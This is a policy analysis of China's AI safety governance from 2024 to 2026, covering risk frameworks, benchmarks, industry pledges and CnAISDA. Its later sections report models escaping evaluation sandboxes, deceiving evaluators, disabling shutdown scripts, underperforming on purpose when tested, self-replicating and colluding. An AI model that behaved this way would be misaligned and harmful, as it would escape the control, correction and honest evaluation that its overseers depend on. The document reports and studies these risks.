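The standards bodies made more detailed plans. In January 2025 TC260 published a draft plan of 24 current and future standards, including planned ones on loss of control, alignment and the safety of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves). TC260 also proposed a guide to building "guardrails" against loss of control, but Concordia AI could not tell whether anyone was writing it. In March a new committee under the industry ministry, MIIT, drafted its own plan, with standards on subjects such as interpretability and agents due in two to three years.

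In practice, work on content came first. TC260's standards on labelling AI-generated material were in force by October 2025, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025).

The national AI law that the State Council had announced in 2023 made even less progress. The Third Plenum Decision names seven laws to pass or amend by 2029, and none of them is about AI. In March 2025 the legislature's standing committee promised only to "strengthen legislative research" on the subject. Later that year Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argued that China should pass a comprehensive law and then empower the State Council to suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk AI technologies. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that Zhou acknowledged disagreement among Chinese lawyers over whether such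 a law was needed.

Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* explains that the delay suited the CAC because the regulator had become cautious about new binding rules but could keep its influence through TC260, which updates the framework every year. In July 2026 the state planning commission spoke of speeding up the law, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026).

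### Version 2.0 and a competing order of priorities

TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre released the second version of the framework on 15 September 2025. It has five grades of risk: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the grade depends on how intelligent a system is, where people use it and how widely. Ten days later, TC260 invited organisations to help turn the grading system into a formal standard.

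The new version also covers catastrophic risk more fully. It warns that extremists and terrorists might obtain knowledge about weapons through AI systems that retrieve information from outside sources. To address loss of control, it proposes circuit breakers and "one-click control" in extreme situations, which are more direct than the emergency measures of 2024. An appendix on trustworthy AI begins with the principle that humans should keep the final decision at critical stages.

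The authors also warned that open models, whose weights anyone can download and modify, make it easier for criminals to train malicious versions. As a remedy, they proposed only more assessment of how flaws spread from one model to another. A circuit breaker would also do little once copies are running on other people's computers.

Sheehan and Singer think the framework was written mainly for a domestic audience. The committee released it at a Chinese cybersecurity event, not at the UN meetings a week later, and the first version had already led to domestic standards. The official English translation and the references to GAIGI suggest that China wanted foreign readers too. But the domestic reading is more convincing, because a text meant only for diplomacy would hardly justify the work of drafting a grading standard.

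Two months later, MIIT's think tank CAICT ranked the risks differently in its 2025 report, which weighs each risk's severity, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology. CAICT rated loss of control over artificial general intelligence "medium-low priority" because it judged this risk extremely severe but unlikely in the near term. It ranked data leaks from chatbots in certain industries higher, at medium priority, because they were less severe but much more likely. CAICT still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control.

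This method is poorly suited to catastrophic risks. If low likelihood and immature technology both count against a danger, it will rise up the list only when there is less time to prepare. CAICT's ranking still matters because the think tank tests models and helps write standards, and the authors' affiliations included MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security. The translation newsletter ChinAI reported a similar narrowing in CAICT's own safety benchmark. The April 2024 version included tests for power seeking and hostility to humanity, but the May 2025 update reported only on hallucination, the invention of facts.

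CAICT paid much more attention to hacking. It tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, and rated nine medium risk and two high risk. In one set of tests, non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts (Concordia AI).

### The warnings of September 2026

Guangming Online's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) reports that Wang Lihong, a deputy head of the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, listed five kinds of AI risk at a press conference on 1 September 2026. Under the second, Wang warned that the risk of "extreme loss of control" was emerging and required great vigilance. The evidence was that several technology giants had recently disclosed that models under safety evaluation had escaped their sandboxes and attacked real outside systems.

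Wang's fifth risk was foreign "technological hegemony", including export controls and allegedly false test reports that smeared other countries' models. Wang thus treated loss of control as an observed technical problem but also saw AI safety testing as a possible weapon against China.

TC260 published the third version of its framework on 14 September. In its preface, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, and that its speed and direction might escape human prediction and control. The framework calls for research into shared norms on "catastrophic risks" (灾难性风险). The 2024 version promised timely action against threats to national security, the public interest and individual rights, and this one adds threats to human survival and development. It also includes a principle on preventing loss of control, which the first version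 lacked.

The classification of risks also changed. Loss of control is still listed among the wider effects of AI on society, but related behaviour now also appears near the top of the list, among the inherent risks of models. A model may take permissions or resources without authorisation, refuse instructions, deceive its evaluators or hide what it can do. Deception was the red line that had no counterpart in 2024. A box describes models that reportedly disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, or performed worse on purpose when they recognised a test.

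The third version is still guidance. In an interview republished in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, called it a yardstick that regulators could use to judge companies. Enforcement still focused mostly on other problems, such as abuses of AI. In July 2026 the CAC had reported taking action against more than 14,000 products and removing over six million items of illegal information in the first phase of a campaign against such abuses, according to Merits & Tree.

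Journalists disagreed about how new the concern was. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had already been preparing for some of the dangers that American researchers described. AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks*, published in Hürriyet Daily News, said they had concentrated on immediate risks such as deepfakes until AI's hacking ability changed their view. The successive frameworks support the Straits Times' account of official thinking, but AFP's account is closer to what the CAC had enforced.

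More than two years after the plenum ordered an oversight system, the Minister of State Security, Chen Yixin, called for the swift creation of a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). Chen named six principal risks, including a threat to the security of China's political regime, according to Rao's *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026).

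## December 2024 to February 2025: company pledges and a Chinese counterpart to the AI safety institutes

Chinese AI companies made safety commitments three months after TC260 published its first risk framework. The AI Industry Alliance (AIIA), an industry body that works closely with the think tank CAICT, released the commitments on 24 December 2024 with 17 signatories. Concordia AI called them the strongest collective position that Chinese industry had yet taken on AI safety.

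### What the companies promised

Most of China's leading AI developers signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). They included Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and a ByteDance subsidiary, along with the start-ups DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. The other signatories were the older AI companies iFlytek, SenseTime, Megvii and Fourth Paradigm, the security firm 360, China Mobile, and an AI subsidiary of China Telecom. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, did not sign.

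The companies made six pledges:

1. They will put a named leader and a specialised team in charge of AI safety, define "realistic safety risk baselines", and manage risks from development through deployment, including when they release a model openly.
2. They will have red teams, testers who play the part of attackers, examine each model before its release or update.
3. They will protect training data from poisoning, and keep business secrets and users' data from leaking out through the model.
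4. They will monitor the hardware and software that their systems run on, try to break into them, and prepare a response to incidents.
5. They will tell the public what a model can do, where it falls short and what risks it carries.
6. They will research the safety of frontier applications such as AI agents and robots, including "potential biases, discrimination, or uncontrollable elements", and publish what they find.

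A careful software company could sign most of these pledges without any interest in catastrophic risk. Only the phrase "uncontrollable elements" comes close to loss of control, and no pledge mentions weapons. For large models, the second pledge calls for testing their performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law, all ordinary commercial uses.

AIIA attached no penalties to the pledges, but CAICT asked the companies to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying them out, including how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for testing. According to Concordia AI, CAICT also referred the companies to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and encouraged them to share their own methods of evaluating risk.

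The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are stricter than the Chinese text on the points that matter most for catastrophic risk. Companies that signed them promised to set thresholds for severe risks and to explain what they would do if a model reached one. In the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). The nearest equivalent in the Chinese text is the "baselines", but the text doesn't specify what happens when a model falls below one. Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax had signed both documents by the end of the Paris summit in February 2025, so at least those three had agreed in writing to set thresholds.

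### Convergence or content control?

Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, saw a "surprising consensus" between developers in the two countries. Some of the wording in the Chinese commitments is identical to that of the Seoul commitments, and Singer concluded that the Seoul text had directly inspired them. In Singer's account, China often launches a domestic version of an international idea, in the Party's own vocabulary, before it joins the international effort. For example, Xi announced GAIGI two weeks before China signed the Bletchley Declaration.

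Singer acknowledged that the Chinese companies had left out red lines. The reason was probably economic, since the government wanted to show that it welcomed AI after an earlier crackdown on technology companies had done lasting damage. Singer still expected the pledges to matter because AIIA had a record of anticipating regulation. Its working groups made recommendations and drew up an industry pledge in 2019 and 2020, and these contributed to the later rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

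Alex Colville of the China Media Project thinks this consensus is largely imagined. His main evidence is a national standard for generative AI, due to take effect in November 2025, which requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least once a month. The questions must cover 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values" such as undermining national unity and endangering national security. One of the bodies that drafted the standard helped write sample questions that treat Taiwan's democratisation as a threat to national unity, and some academic research and public art as possible terrorism or extremism.

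Ten of the 17 signatories contributed to the standard. Colville infers that the signatories probably use "AI safety and security" in the standard's sense, including when they promise red-teaming. Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. The models from DeepSeek and Zhipu, both signatories, named none and replied with stock statements about the government's protection of ethnic cultures.

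Singer's account explains the text of the pledges better. None of the six concerns political content, and an organisation interested only in censorship would have had little reason to refer companies to OpenAI's and Anthropic's risk policies. The overlap in authorship is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a company that needs the CAC's approval has good reason to help write the CAC's tests, whatever its other concerns.

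But Colville's account better describes what companies actually test. Unlike AIIA, the CAC can keep a chatbot off the market, so a safety team with limited time will deal with the political questions first. CAICT itself has said that foreign safety tests tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones concentrate on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values (Concordia AI). When CAICT and Ant Group jointly tested DeepSeek's R1 model, they found sensitive material in 6% of its reasoning processes and called this a "new type of content security risk", according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

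CAICT's work has since broadened. Its 2025 update of the safety benchmark made frontier risks one of five subjects, a change that Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* described as a significant expansion. ChinAI also withdrew its earlier judgement that the benchmark had narrowed to hallucination, because it had overlooked the detailed tests of coding models. But CAICT has published most results without naming the models, so outsiders can't easily hold a particular company to its pledge.

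### Rival bids for a Chinese institute

Some of the scientists who had signed the international statements wanted a Chinese equivalent of the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States had announced in November 2023. Several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's annual conference in June 2024. When the Third Plenum called for AI safety oversight a month later, many observers expected a national institute to follow.

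Singer and colleagues, who interviewed dozens of people about what happened next, describe a contest to become China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai founded institutions that might fill the role, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. Zeng Yi was especially active, announcing a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024 and later leading a safety institute for the city of Beijing. In a speech at the UN in September 2024, Zeng showed a slide that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", roughly analogous to a safety institute.

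That is a literal translation of the Chinese name of the body that finally emerged in February 2025. Its English name is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Xue Lan introduced it at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes, and Andrew Yao gave a keynote speech.

CnAISDA has eight founding members, according to Concordia AI:

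- Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation
- three state-backed laboratories: the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- two think tanks under the industry ministry: CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID)

CCID was the surprising member because it had played little part in international AI policy. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support, or argue for industrial development among members who care more about safety.

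The English name puts "safety" before "development", and the Chinese name reverses the order. Singer and colleagues think the founders may have wanted to stress safety to foreigners and development at home. This is plausible, although the Chinese order also follows the official formula "development and security", which the 2023 generative AI measures used.

### The founding text

Most of the founding document's stronger language on safety also appears in its Chinese version, which suggests that it wasn't meant only for foreigners. Both versions refer to AI systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans", and both call for the international community to be able to stop people from distributing and running dangerous models. This language is stronger than what the Party's leaders or TC260 had used by then, and stronger than that of France and India, which had announced their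 own institutes a month earlier without discussing the possibility that advanced AI might be hard to control.

The one important difference between the English and Chinese texts concerns early warning. The English text calls on scientists and governments to "set early warning thresholds" for such systems, a phrase close to the scientists' Venice statement of September 2024. The Chinese text calls for early warning (预警) but doesn't mention thresholds. Developers and regulators can test a system against a threshold, so the Chinese wording is less demanding.

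The document's other proposals are consistent with GAIGI. It proposes the UN as the central forum, calls for joint action against disinformation and terrorists' use of AI, and asks leading countries to help developing ones build their capacity.

The passage on dangerous models is also in some tension with the views of Fu Ying, who became the association's main public advocate. In an opinion article about the launch, Fu defended open-source AI against Yoshua Bengio's warnings. She conceded that open models might be easier to misuse, but argued that their transparency helps people find problems. That may be true of software flaws, but finding a problem in a dangerous model doesn't stop the model from spreading.

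### A network without a laboratory

Britain gave its institute about £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff, who test frontier models for dangerous abilities. As of June 2025, CnAISDA appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own. Its address and telephone number belonged to Tsinghua, and its website was only in English. Some members, such as CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory, test models, but they did so before joining. Singer and colleagues therefore see the association mainly as a way to represent China abroad and advise the government at home.

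At first the only evidence of official support came from the association's own leaders. Fu wrote that it was "established with government support", but did not say which department gave it. In July 2025 Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre under the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body, said publicly that the members had founded CnAISDA "with the support of the government". This was the first confirmation by an official, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. His statement confirms that the state approves of the association, but does not show whether any ministry funds it, directs it or has to listen to it.

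With a network, Beijing didn't have to choose between the rival groups, and it could send respected scientists to international meetings without creating a regulator that might slow down Chinese developers. Canada, France and India had also built their institutes from existing organisations, so the design does not in itself show that China was less serious. The network's lack of a budget and testing role is better evidence of that.

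The government's support probably came mostly from wanting a seat in international talks, as Singer and colleagues conclude. China sent a vice premier to Paris, after sending only a vice minister to Bletchley. But wanting a seat doesn't explain why the founding text mentions loss of control, since France and India got seats without mentioning it. The convictions of Yao, Xue and Zeng are a more likely explanation.

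The timing was poor, because at the same summit US Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and the American institute's founding director had recently resigned. In March 2025 the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, which bars American organisations from trading with it or transferring technology to it. The listing does not forbid other contact. But *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a later AI Frontiers article by Singer and colleagues, points out that the limits are unclear on a subject as technical as AI and that the listing is bound to discourage exchanges.

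It is harder to tell whether CnAISDA's scientists have influenced Chinese leaders. The official summary of the Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues took this as a sign that the association might be shaping the leadership's thinking. But Zheng Nanning, the former Xi'an Jiaotong University president who briefed the Politburo, is not among the association's leaders listed by AI Frontiers. Zheng warned in July that AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control", so concern had evidently spread beyond the association's best-known scientists, whether or not they caused it.

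### The pledges reissued

CnAISDA organised its first major event in China, a plenary session on development and safety, at the World AI Conference in July 2025. There, CAICT and other members presented a revised version of the company pledges. According to CAICT's announcement, republished by the Chinese security site Secrss, the new version adds pledges to prevent frontier risks and increase international cooperation.

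The first five pledges barely changed. The sixth is now clearer about misuse. It commits companies to study how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields" and to prevent abuse in high-risk situations, but it doesn't define either term. CAICT could have been more specific, since its head, Yu Xiaohui, warned at the same session that people might misuse AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The revision also removed the references to agents, robots and "uncontrollable elements", which were the pledges' only hint of loss of control. A new seventh pledge covers international dialogue and public education about AI.

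Accounts differ on whether DeepSeek took part. AI Frontiers reports that it was "conspicuously absent" from the second round. Concordia AI reports that five companies joined the original 17: Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) also counts 22 signatories, which suggests that no company had left. But only 18 companies disclosed their safety practices in July 2025. DeepSeek may have been one of the four signatories that did not, which would reconcile the accounts, but none of these sources confirms it.

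CAICT's website lists 43 disclosed practices, on subjects such as team structure, risk baselines and red-teaming methods, but Concordia AI found the summaries fairly generic and learned little from them about what any particular company does.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory's thresholds

That month, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a founding member of CnAISDA, published a risk management framework for developers of general-purpose models. The framework included the thresholds missing from the company pledges. Concordia AI co-wrote the framework, so its praise for it is not independent.

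The framework grew out of what the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, calls the "45-degree law", the idea that safety should advance in proportion to capability. It sets red lines and early warning indicators for seven dangers:

- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- AI research that a system carries out without human control
- strategic deception and scheming
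- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

The laboratory then evaluated 18 leading Chinese and foreign models for signs that they had passed an indicator or a red line. It used Inspect, the British institute's testing software. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the work had brought Chinese evaluations closer to American and British ones in the risks they cover and the methods they use.

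This is much better evidence for convergence than the company pledges, because the laboratory defined the dangers and then ran the tests. It covers loss of control in far more detail than TC260's framework did at the time. But it is a guideline from a research institute, and developers are free to ignore it.

Concordia AI now tracks similar risks on its own monitoring platform. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control was stagnating. By August its risk indices had risen severalfold and multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

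### Compliance in 2026

AI Frontiers reported in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. For the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 *AI Safety Index*, seven outside experts graded companies on their safety practices. Zhipu (listed under its international name, Z.ai) and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-minus, and DeepSeek received an F. None of the three had published a safety framework, and all three failed on risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities.

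Zhipu's missing framework breaks a promise it made in the Seoul commitments. Alibaba and DeepSeek signed only the Chinese pledges, which cover internal risk management and testing, and they may be doing both in private. The fifth Chinese pledge, on transparency, is easier to check, and the Future of Life Institute gave each company a D or D-minus for sharing information.

Its reviewers, who included Zeng Yi from China, described reliance on government guidance as "complete passivity" in the face of existential risk. The American company xAI and the French company Mistral also failed, and xAI scored below both Zhipu and Alibaba. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did better, but they had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development unilaterally if their models approached red lines. This is partly why Western and Chinese commitments have become more alike.

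Regulators get quicker results. According to Merits & Tree, in July 2026 the CAC credited several signatories with new measures during its campaign against AI abuses. Alibaba had improved its keyword blocking, and Zhipu had built a model to moderate text and images. MiniMax was detecting and blocking attempts to write viruses and phishing software, the only one of these measures aimed at a danger beyond content. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* likewise found that China's frontier laboratories generally treat safety as compliance rather than as a research priority of their own. Several people told Asia Society that American chip restrictions make this worse by leaving less computing power for safety tests. That may well be true, but the restrictions don't prevent a company from publishing a framework.

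There were signs of change in autumn 2026. Concordia AI reported in its September and October briefings that Zhipu released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, ByteDance set up a new safety department and Moonshot restricted Kimi's use for cyberattacks. Moonshot was not one of the 22 signatories, so the pledges can't explain its decision.

CnAISDA has remained less prominent in China than its members. CAICT's January 2026 report mentions the association as the host of a side event at the 2025 World AI Conference but doesn't describe any testing by it. When China expanded its domestic safety work in 2026, TC260 created an AI safety working group, and CAICT invited companies to submit their models for a new round of evaluations in June and July.
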